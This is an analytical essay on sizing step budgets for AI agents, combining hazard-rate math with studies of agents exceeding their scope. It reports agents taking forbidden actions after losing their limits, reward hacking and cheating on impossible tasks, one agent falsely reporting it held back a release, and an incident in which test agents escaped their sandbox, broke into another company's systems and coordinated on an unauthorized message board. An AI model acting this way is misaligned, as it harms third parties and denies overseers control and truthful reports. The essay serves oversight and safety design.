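A monitor raises d only if it can end the run. Merely recording what happened doesn't change that run's risk, and an agent that hides its behavior lowers d. Bringing the ceiling in the example down to 1% without a cap would require a d of 0.0245. If those stops fell at random, the monitor would end 49% of all runs and only 40% of tasks would be completed, about the same as with the 27-step cap. A monitor is useful because its stops can be better targeted than random ones. If it checks each action before the harness carries it out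 and blocks the bad ones, it lowers b and can let the other runs continue.

Making safe stops more frequent by raising g to 0.0295, nearly six times its original value, would also lower the ceiling to 1% and completions to 40%. An agent that gave up mostly on impossible tasks would lose far fewer completions.

### Many agents at once

A small risk per run becomes a large one across many runs. If N agents each have a risk F of going out of scope, the chance that at least one does is

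1 − (1 − F)^N

With 100 agents like the one in the example, each with a 27-step budget, the chance that at least one goes out of scope is about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole fleet at 1%, ten agents could have two steps each. A hundred agents would exceed that tolerance at the first step, with a 4.9% chance that at least one goes out of scope, so no step budget is small enough. The only remedies are to lower e or run fewer agents.

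The total number of steps can be misleading. The 100 agents may take up to 2,700 steps between them, but a single agent with a 2,700-step budget has a risk of only 1.96%, because it stops when its one task is done. When one of the 100 agents finishes its own task, the others carry on. The two risks would match only if the hazards were identical throughout and every agent stopped as soon as any one of them reached an ending.

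The formula assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that one agent going out of scope does not change the chance that another will. Running the agents in separate conversations does not guarantee independence, because agents that share a model, an environment or a hard task may fail together. Wang and colleagues note that copies of one model tend to share errors. Without independence, the chance that at least one of the 100 agents goes out of scope could be anywhere from 0.98% to 98%.

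At the low end of that range, either all 100 agents stay in scope or all 100 go out of scope at once, perhaps because they all find the same exposed password. The average number that go out of scope is about one across the whole range, so the low end is no safer by that measure. If agents share their findings, a discovery by one may also change the hazards for all the others.

### The half-life model of task success

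A constant hazard is also the basis of a well-known model of how agents fail at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T₅₀)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and T₅₀, the half-life, is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent with a five-hour time horizon should succeed on 80% of 97-minute tasks, 90% of 46-minute tasks, and 99% of tasks that take about four minutes. Ord attributes this pattern to long tasks being made up of many smaller ones, where failing any one fails the whole task.

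An overseer cannot use a half-life to set e. A half-life, like any time horizon, is measured in minutes of what METR (2026) calls serial human labor, not in the agent's steps. More importantly, failing a task is different from doing harm. An agent can fail by handing in a wrong answer that hurts nobody, or succeed by using a password it had no right to use. The question of whether hazards stay constant still applies to out-of-scope actions, and data on task failure are useful for studying it because they are far more plentiful.

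Ord tested the model on METR's measurements of 170 tasks of different lengths. The half-life curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve and has one parameter per agent instead of two. But its predictions for high success rates were slightly off. Under a constant hazard, the time horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the one for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about a quarter, 15 minutes compared with 59. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

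In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, k, for the direction of the hazard:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

The constant λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as the half-life model's. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. The estimated k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. METR's factors of four to six correspond to a k of roughly 0.8 to 0.6. Ord concluded that agents do worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their time horizon and better on longer ones.

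*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a set of tasks can appear to have a falling hazard even if the hazard never changes within any task. The curve therefore cannot establish that the hazard falls as an agent works on a task. If it did fall, and the same held for out-of-scope actions, this would favor long budgets, because an agent that had behaved well for an hour would be safer in the next hour.

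Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a constant failure hazard of 1% per minute, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 10%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so the remaining attempts are mainly on easy ones and the average hazard is 1.5%. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao proves that METR's type of curve is, for most models, compatible with falling, constant or rising hazards within a task.

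Repeating the same task can help show whether the hazard is constant or rises during a task. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. If it rises, two successes at the one-hour task are more likely, because the second hour of a long task is riskier than the first. In the Weibull case, two successes at a task of length t are as likely as one at a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. With k = 2, for example, the equivalent task is about 1.4 times as long.

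Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found signs of a rising hazard. In METR's earlier data release, the test ruled out a constant or falling hazard at the usual 95% level for all five of the most capable models. In the later release, it did so for three of five. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the test no longer ruled out a constant or falling hazard for any of the ten leading models. No model in either release showed a clearly falling hazard.

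Even the positive results depend on the assumption that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a two-hour task. The data would look the same if longer tasks were harder for agents from the start. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths. For now, an overseer has no good reason to assume that an agent becomes safer the longer it runs.

### When the hazard changes during a run

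The competing-hazards model also works when hazards vary. If eₜ and hₜ are the values at step t, the risk is

F(K) = e₁ + e₂(1 − h₁) + e₃(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) + …

with K terms, and the largest admissible budget is the last K for which this sum stays within the tolerance. The difficulty is knowing how the hazards change.

Hazards can rise because an agent builds on its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and estimates that something like it occurs in 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks. In a simple model from Wang and colleagues, a run starts without errors, has a 3% chance per step of picking one up, and after that has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. The hazard of failure is zero at the first step, about 1% at step 11 and 2% at step 31, even though neither probability changes. Only about one run in ten survives 100 steps.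 If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of noticing and correcting the error, about six in ten survive, and the hazard levels off at around 0.5%.

The mix of tasks can also make the hazard rise. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, and on those tasks the agent in the worked example has an e of 0.005, ten times the usual figure. Runs on possible tasks gradually finish, so after 100 steps, 35% of the runs still going are on impossible tasks, and the average hazard of an out-of-scope action has roughly doubled, from 0.095% to 0.21%. Zhao's point applies here in reverse, because no single run has become more dangerous. But an overseer who cannot tell which tasks are impossible should treat a long run as a warning sign.

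Other hazards are highest at the start. An agent might misread its instructions and overstep them immediately, or explore an unfamiliar system more freely at first. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, had eight older models play a 20-step game in 84,540 runs. At each step the agent could take a small reward and end the game, or wait for a larger one. Of all runs, 17.6% ended early, including 6.2% at the first step. GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, and Llama 3.1 8B had two peaks. Taking a reward early is hardly dangerous, but the results suggest that one model's hazard curve does not reliably predict another's.

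The next table shows how much the shape matters. It keeps s and g from the worked example and changes only the hazard of an out-of-scope action.

| Hazard per step | Risk with a 27-step cap | Risk with no cap | Largest budget for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for 20 steps, then 0.01% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 11 steps |
| 0.05% throughout | 0.98% | 1.96% | 27 steps |
| 0.01% for 20 steps, then 0.1% | 0.55% | 2.5% | 37 steps |

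The cap removes most of the risk when the hazard rises during the run, because it cuts off the dangerous part. When the hazard falls, the cap removes only about a tenth of the risk and still prevents half of the completions. In that case, an overseer would do better to supervise the first 20 steps closely and then let the agent continue.

### Why a safe budget may not stay safe

All these calculations assume that the hazards do not depend on the budget, which is reasonable if the agent does not know about the limit and cannot work it out. An agent that does know may hurry, cut corners or give up early, in which case changing K also changes e, s and g.

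Suppose an overseer measures the worked example's hazards in trials without a limit, calculates a K_max of 27 and tells the agent the limit. The agent behaves as before until five steps remain, then rushes, and its hazard of an out-of-scope action rises tenfold to 0.005. The risk over 27 steps is now 2.2%, more than twice the tolerance and higher than with no limit.

Shortening the budget makes this worse. If the agent always rushes its last five steps, a 100-step budget carries a risk of 2.0%, while a five-step budget carries 2.4% because the agent rushes from start to finish. A smaller budget can never increase the risk if the hazards at each step are fixed, but it can once the agent adjusts to the number of steps it has left. An agent that sees its budget running out might instead hand the task back sooner, which would raise g and lower the risk.

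Bouke therefore limits K_max to the conditions in which the hazards were measured. A risk measured with a disclosed 50-step budget is valid for that budget, but not necessarily for one of 27 or 200 steps. An overseer who tells the agent its limit should measure the risk again whenever the limit changes. If the limit is hidden, one set of 100-step trials can provide estimates for every budget up to 100 steps, provided the tasks, tools and permissions stay the same.

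## Evidence on whether longer runs are riskier

In several studies, agents that run longer go out of scope more often, but none of the studies shows that running longer in itself makes an agent more dangerous. Part of the increase comes from longer runs having more steps at which something can go wrong. The risk at each step might also rise during a run, for instance because the agent loses track of its instructions. Or hard tasks might explain both the longer runs and the scope violations, because an agent that cannot finish keeps going and tries worse approaches. A cap leaves fewer chances for error, but an agent that has lost track of its instructions or faces an impossible task usually needs a different remedy.

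### Longer horizons and unreliable tools

Jiang and Tang (2026) test the effect of run length most directly, in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within rules about budgets, rooms, food and transport. They added rules that resemble real company policies, such as buying only from authorized vendors and asking the user before a costly or risky step. In one version, they let the agent continue past 50 steps, compared with the usual 10 to 20 for benchmarks like this, with no feedback or human help. In another, the tools sometimes failed briefly or returned partial or slightly misformatted output. A separate language model checked every step against the rules.

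Both changes lowered compliance across the models. Compliance fell more for rules the user had stated explicitly than for common-sense ones, such as not sending the traveler to the same restaurant twice.

Jiang and Tang measured compliance over whole episodes, so their result does not establish that late steps are riskier than early ones. A longer run can score worse just because it has more steps. At a constant 1% chance of a breach per step, 14% of 15-step runs would contain a breach, compared with 39% of 50-step runs. Unreliable tools also add steps, because the agent has to retry. Many of the rules concern the quality of the itinerary, and breaking them would harm nobody.

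A case from their later experiments is better evidence that risk can rise within a run. An agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00 without using a plane. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, checked the alternatives, and then decided to book a flight as an exception. When the request carried no urgency, the agent also found no suitable option, but it refused. The agent became willing to break the rule because of what it learned during the run. If there had been a suitable train, it could have made as many searches without any reason to consider a flight.

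### When the agent loses its instructions

A long conversation eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can process at once. Many harnesses then replace older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary tends to record the agent's goal and progress, but it can easily omit restrictions on what the agent may do.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such an omission in 1,800 runs with five models. The agents did simulated office and technical work, such as sorting email or preparing a software release. In the main experiment, Ying and colleagues varied whether the agent could still see its limits and whether a forbidden action was available, but the agent always had a permitted way to proceed. They counted a loss of control only when an unauthorized action changed something in the simulated environment. Each figure in the table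 covers 300 runs.

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits visible | 0% | 9.33% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because those agents had no way to overstep. Adding urgency to the task made much less difference than removing the limits.

In ten new kinds of task, again with the limits missing and a forbidden action available, agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models. When Ying and colleagues repeated the runs with the limits restored, the rate fell to zero. They then compared two kinds of conversation summary on four of the tasks with high rates. Agents lost control in 87 of 100 runs when the summary omitted the limits, but never when the summary kept them or when the agents still had the full conversation.

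In one task, the agent was told to prepare a plan for reversing a failed software release but not to carry it out, and to wait for the person in charge of the release if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. The summary then given to the agent included the goal of restoring the service and the fact that a direct reversal was possible, but omitted the instruction to wait. The agent reversed the release on the next turn, the third of the run. When the summary kept the instruction to wait, the same model asked for permission.

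Ying and colleagues varied what the agent could see, not how long it ran, which is why that violation came at turn three. They also designed the faulty summaries to omit the limits, so the 87% figure does not estimate how often ordinary compaction causes problems. Run length matters here only because long runs trigger compaction. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the conversation would reach 100,000 tokens after 150 steps. If the harness compacts at that point, a 100-step cap prevents compaction.

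It would be better for the harness to store the operator's limits separately and reinsert them after every compaction, which protects runs of any length. The overseer should not expect the agent to reveal that a limit is missing. In one run, an agent reported that it was holding back a release, then published it on the next turn. Agents that could see their limits still overstepped them in 28 of 300 runs, so removing the agent's ability to take the forbidden action is safer than relying on a visible limit.

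### When the agent copies its own past

An agent might gradually stop following its instructions even when they remain intact, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report* using a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's main goal was to hold stocks with low emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for a set number of steps, up to 64. It then had ten steps to return to the main goal.

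All four models, which date from 2024, drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. In another test, they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, and drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

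Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with models released up to late 2025. Over 30 steps of messages urging the agent to abandon its goal, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the goal almost perfectly. Several of these models did worse when they continued a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved even further from the goal after taking over.

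The length of the bad history also seemed to matter. When the new model took over after a 16-step temporary phase and ten steps in which GPT-4o mini should have switched back, two models consistently recovered within ten steps. After a 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did. These results come from ten runs per setup, and a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, gave different results. The models tested are also well behind today's best models.

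If these results hold for newer agents, an overseer should worry less about how many steps a run has taken than about what the conversation already contains. If a run stops at its cap and then resumes in the same conversation, all the earlier behavior stays in the agent's context. Starting a new conversation with the original instructions, the checked files and a short progress note removes most of it.

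### Effort, and tasks that no model had solved

In July 2026, agents in internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents working on separate tasks had also been exchanging messages on an improvised board that nobody had authorized. OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains some of the best available data on persistence and risk.

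OpenAI had run the agents at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks while it works. Some levels went far beyond what customers can buy. According to Bouke, who read the values from OpenAI's chart, about 0% of agents took part in the message board at the three lowest of seven settings, and about 7% did at the highest. OpenAI concluded that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and eventually join the board. This supports a link between persistence and risk, but it doesn't give a risk per step, because reasoning effort is not a count of steps.

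Task difficulty had a much stronger association. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Bouke converts this into a ratio. If agents had discussed 100 tasks, 93 would have come from the 198 never-solved tasks (47% of that group) and seven from the 700 solved tasks (1%). A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed, and this ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks the agents discussed.

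Extra chances alone could explain a ratio of 47 only if agents took at least 47 times as many steps on a typical never-solved task. Being stuck probably also changed what they did. However, the ratio doesn't measure the increase in risk for a single run, because it compares tasks, several agents may have worked on each one, and a message from one agent could draw in others.

OpenAI's explanation combines impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. Training also contributed. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that some had rewarded models for getting results through routes they were not meant to use, and that one kind of probing became more common as training went on.

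The agents seem to have known the limits they broke. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days that two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent at OpenAI. Bouke quotes its finding that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". Restoring the limits after compaction worked very well in Ying and colleagues' experiments, but it would not help an agent that knows the limits and oversteps them anyway.

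OpenAI later tested how often its models would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and harness that customers get. If risk were proportional to the number of steps, a hundredfold reduction would require capping a 300-step run at three steps.

### Why 840 runs showed no effect of effort

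*Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) also varied reasoning effort and found no violations. Xu and Wu ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, at the lowest and highest effort in their study. The agents did 14 kinds of office work, such as coding invoices and sorting bug reports. Xu and Wu fixed their analysis plan before collecting the data but did not register it with an outside body.

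Each task's instructions required 100% completion, but one or two items were impossible to complete legitimately, so an agent that followed the rules could reach only 80% to 90%. In two of the three versions of each task, the agent could reach 100% by using a forbidden tool. In the third version, the tool had no effect on the score.

No agent tried to use the forbidden tool in any of the 840 runs, but the true rate of attempts could still be above zero. The data are compatible with a rate of up to 3.5% for each group of 84 Terra runs and up to 5.2% for each group of 56 Sol runs. Pooling the 280 highest-effort runs in which the tool would have worked lowers the limit to about 1.1%, if the runs are comparable. At a rate of 7%, about 20 of those 280 runs would have included an attempt.

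Higher effort led the agents to investigate more, but they did not use what they learned to cheat. The share of Terra runs in which the agent checked how the score was calculated rose from 47.6% to 72.6% in the version where the tool worked but nothing on screen mentioned it, and from 39.3% to 78.6% in the version where the tool did nothing.

The harness in Xu and Wu's study did not block forbidden calls, and the agents never attempted any. This contradicts Bouke's suggestion that the two results are compatible because the harness blocked such calls.

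The settings differed in ways that could explain the results better. Xu and Wu's agents had an approved procedure for items they could not complete, so they could do the whole job properly and still miss the target. OpenAI's agents faced many tasks that no model had solved, and they rarely gave up. Xu and Wu's agents were also explicitly forbidden to use the one tool that would have helped them cheat, whereas OpenAI's agents could explore a much more open environment. The office work was also light. The median Terra run used 72 reasoning tokens at low effort and 408 at high effort, and no run could exceed 32 rounds of tool use.

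GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both records, although an internal research model did most of the damage in the OpenAI incident. The same model can therefore behave very differently in different settings. The simplest interpretation is that extra effort adds risk mainly when an agent has no acceptable way to finish and an unguarded way to cheat. An operator who gives agents clear rules and lets them set aside impossible items has little reason to worry about a higher effort setting for routine office work. Nobody has tested whether this holds for long, open-ended projects.

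### What 22 incidents have in common

Of the 22 incident reports in Bouke's audit, six describe tasks that agents could not complete within their limits, and nine do not specify whether completion was possible. In three cases the agent overstepped even though the task was feasible, so a task does not have to be impossible for an agent to overstep.

Thirteen reports state that the agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. In 20 of the 22 cases, the environment allowed the agent to affect things outside the approved scope, and in 19 the agent had an open route to the internet. One incident happened in ordinary use, and the rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training.

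These counts help find weak points but cannot show how much length adds to risk. The list contains events serious enough for someone to investigate and publish, so it rarely includes agents that stopped in time, and it has no comparison group of long runs that went well. The number of impossible tasks is also uncertain. Two readers who classified the same reports agreed on whether the task was feasible in only 55% of cases, mostly because one found an answer where the other recorded "unknown".

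More time can also give an agent the chance to stop itself. During three intrusions in outside tests, Google's Gemini stopped each time it recognized that its target was real. A shorter run might have ended before the intrusion, or after it but before Gemini backed away.

Controlled tests show that agents often fail to stop on impossible tasks. Bouke reports results from FeasiGen, a benchmark that makes tasks impossible by removing a tool the agent needs. Across 1,036 such tasks, nine models wrongly continued between 23.5% and 73.9% of the time. Their runs would be long because the tasks were impossible, so difficulty can make length itself look dangerous.

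Continuing a run can also undo a correct decision. In HopRefusalBench, where agents have eight searches to answer a question, searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of initially correct refusals. Letting an agent flag a task for a person can greatly reduce cheating. In ImpossibleBench, which contains coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks without this option and 9% with it.

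### What a larger budget lets an agent finish

A slightly larger budget can let an agent finish its task. Xu and Wu originally allowed 20 rounds of tool use, but in a translation task Terra ran out so often at high effort that they repeated all the runs with a limit of 32, after which none ran out. The same extra rounds could let an agent that has gone astray finish a dangerous project.

There is little evidence on how short a run must be to prevent a dangerous project. Only one of the boundary-crossing benchmarks that Bouke discusses in detail reports how its results change with the token budget. An overseer therefore cannot look up a token limit that would make such a project impossible, and any such limit would go out of date as models improved.

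A cap on each run may also fail to limit a project spread over many runs. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13, and agents in later runs built on information that agents in earlier runs had left in shared storage. Ending every run on time would not have erased that information. Overseers who rely on short runs should clear shared storage between runs, or at least check what agents leave there.

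### What a cap can and cannot fix

The strongest argument for a cap is that a longer run has more chances for something to go wrong. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of how agents change, and a step cap directly limits the number of chances.

The case for a cap is weaker if it rests on the expectation that risk per step rises steadily with time. In the experiments, it rose under particular conditions, such as when the agent lost its limits, inherited a history of bad behavior or discovered that no permitted route would work. A cap can end a run before any of these happens, but the overseer rarely knows when they will happen. For example, the agent that lost its instructions at turn three would have been well within any sensible budget.

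Task difficulty is the best-supported explanation for the worst long runs. A cap helps because runs on impossible tasks tend to last longest. The next table shows how much it helps in the earlier invented example, where one task in ten is impossible and ten times as risky at each step. It gives the share of all runs that would end in a risky action.

| Arrangement | On possible tasks | On impossible tasks | Total | Possible tasks completed |
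|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.8% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 78% |
| 100-step cap | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 73% |
| 50-step cap | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 57% |
| No cap, half of the impossible tasks removed beforehand | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 78% |

Without a cap, the tenth of tasks that are impossible account for about three quarters of the risk. A 100-step cap removes almost a third of the total risk and stops few runs that would have succeeded. A 50-step cap removes about half the risk but stops many such runs. Finding half of the impossible tasks in advance removes slightly more risk than the 100-step cap, without stopping any runs that would have succeeded.

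Some of these tasks are easy to find. In May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and eventually tried to get access it was not supposed to have. Checking beforehand that the agent could open the documents would have prevented this, whatever the agent's budget.

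## Sizing a budget to the task

A cap below the number of steps an agent needs for a task ends runs that would have succeeded. The best guide to that number is a log of the same agent's successful runs on similar tasks. Published time horizons instead indicate how likely the agent is to succeed at all. An overseer should consider that likelihood first, because if the agent will probably fail, a larger budget mostly adds steps to a failed run.

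### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the human time is two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

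The agent then attempts every task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. One way to write the curve is

S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/T₅₀)^β]

Here t and T₅₀ mean the same as in the half-life model, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is T₅₀ / 4^(1/β).

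Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, which makes β about 0.86. The curve predicts 64% success on tasks of two and a half hours and 36% on tasks of ten hours. The two horizons are not independent measurements, because two numbers fix the whole curve. METR points out that improving on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, since it flattens the curve everywhere. An overseer who needs reliability should not rely heavily on a published 80% figure.

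Tasks of similar length also differ a great deal in how reliably an agent completes them. METR tested GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. After a failed run, another attempt might work on a task from the mixed group but probably won't on one from the group it always failed, so a 50% horizon doesn't by itself justify a second try or a longer one.

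METR timed contractors who had never seen the project before, and it compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An overseer who wants to compare a task with a horizon should therefore estimate how long the task would take a newcomer, who might need four hours where an engineer who knows the codebase would need two.

### Where horizons stood in November 2026

Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These latest measurements come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main figures from the news site The Information.

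At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so earlier figures are out of date. METR's first trend line, from March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at a little over five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week.

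Progress is less impressive on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

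An agent fixing a bug can run the tests to see whether it has finished, so its successful runs have a natural length. An agent choosing a research direction has no such signal, and extra steps may only produce a longer argument for a poor choice. The budget for such work should depend on how soon a person ought to look at the result.

### How firm the numbers are

Long horizons have been hard to measure because METR had few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update added much longer tasks, so the warning does not automatically apply to the new figures. However, a working week is well beyond what METR could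 measure reliably in the spring.

Some successes also came from reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the way a task is scored. METR searches its runs for this, has several people check the suspicious ones and corrects the scores. In January it also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored, and added 73 others. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in that revision, mostly because of the changed tasks and chance variation between runs. In March, METR (2026) reported that a later correction to the curve fitting had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

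*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found bigger uncertainties. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting the attempts in which people failed, which METR's averages leave out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike does not change how fast they improve.

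Multiplying a task's human time by a given factor does not always increase its difficulty for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Extrapolation is even riskier, because the four statistical models in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fit METR's past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

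These disputes matter less for setting a budget than they seem to. Correcting a horizon doesn't convert human hours into agent steps. A horizon can help someone decide whether a task is hopeless or a long task is worth trying, and an error of a factor of two or three rarely changes that decision.

### Success rates on delegated work

Figures from inside AI companies are closer to an overseer's situation, because they cover tasks that employees actually handed to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

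| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not account for all of the improvement. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, and researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate.

Success also fell less with length than the half-life model predicts, since a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply only 21% on the longer ones. Researchers may be choosing their longer tasks more carefully, or length may be a weak guide to difficulty. The kind of work matters. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a trained model.

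These rates are far below what one would expect from METR's horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them at 80% success, using METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on other benchmarks. For matched models, the estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. Naam's estimate for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's 80% horizon, which works out to about 12 minutes.

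OpenAI's own percentages also suggest a short horizon. A Weibull curve through the two October figures, placed at three and six hours, reaches 80% at roughly ten minutes. Two points are a weak basis for extrapolating so far, and the tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas a researcher's request may be vague, depend on unwritten context or turn out to be impossible. Most overseers' requests are more like the researcher's. I would therefore treat METR's horizon as an upper limit on what to delegate without help, and expect the practical limit to be much lower.

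For a long task, an overseer may gain more from being available to answer a question than from doubling the budget. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* covers an earlier OpenAI report, with data from January to July. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. Those runs would count as failures in the table above.

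### What twice the steps bought

Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) test budget size directly in *CLASHarness*, a benchmark of 600 tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent receives outdated or contradictory reports from other agents, and has to find out what is true and fix the problem. For example, another agent might report that a software release is healthy while a dashboard shows it failing. The reference solutions take 7 to 18 steps, about 10 on average. The standard budget is 20 steps, and the agent is told this limit.

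Raising the cap from 20 to 40 steps helped some models far more than others. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose by less than 2 percentage points, because it had been reaching the 20-step cap on only 0.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 12.8% to 29.2%, and its cost per solved task fell by about a fifth because more runs had enough steps to finish. Raising the cap to 60 steps increased its success rate only to 30.7%.

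If an agent often hits its cap, that does not prove the cap is too small. Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out of steps on 89.2% of tasks, which Lai and colleagues attribute to repetitive tool calls. With the same 20-step budget, it passed 3.0% of tasks at high reasoning effort and 13.5% at low effort. Lowering the effort setting more than quadrupled the success rate, but an overseer who saw only that the model kept running out of steps might have raised the cap instead.

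Agents can also stop too soon. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 28.7%, in runs that averaged 26.1 steps. It reached its limit on only 1% of tasks, and it often ended a run without cleaning up, for example leaving a shared file locked. More steps would not have fixed that, but a harness that checks for open locks before accepting the agent's claim to be finished might have.

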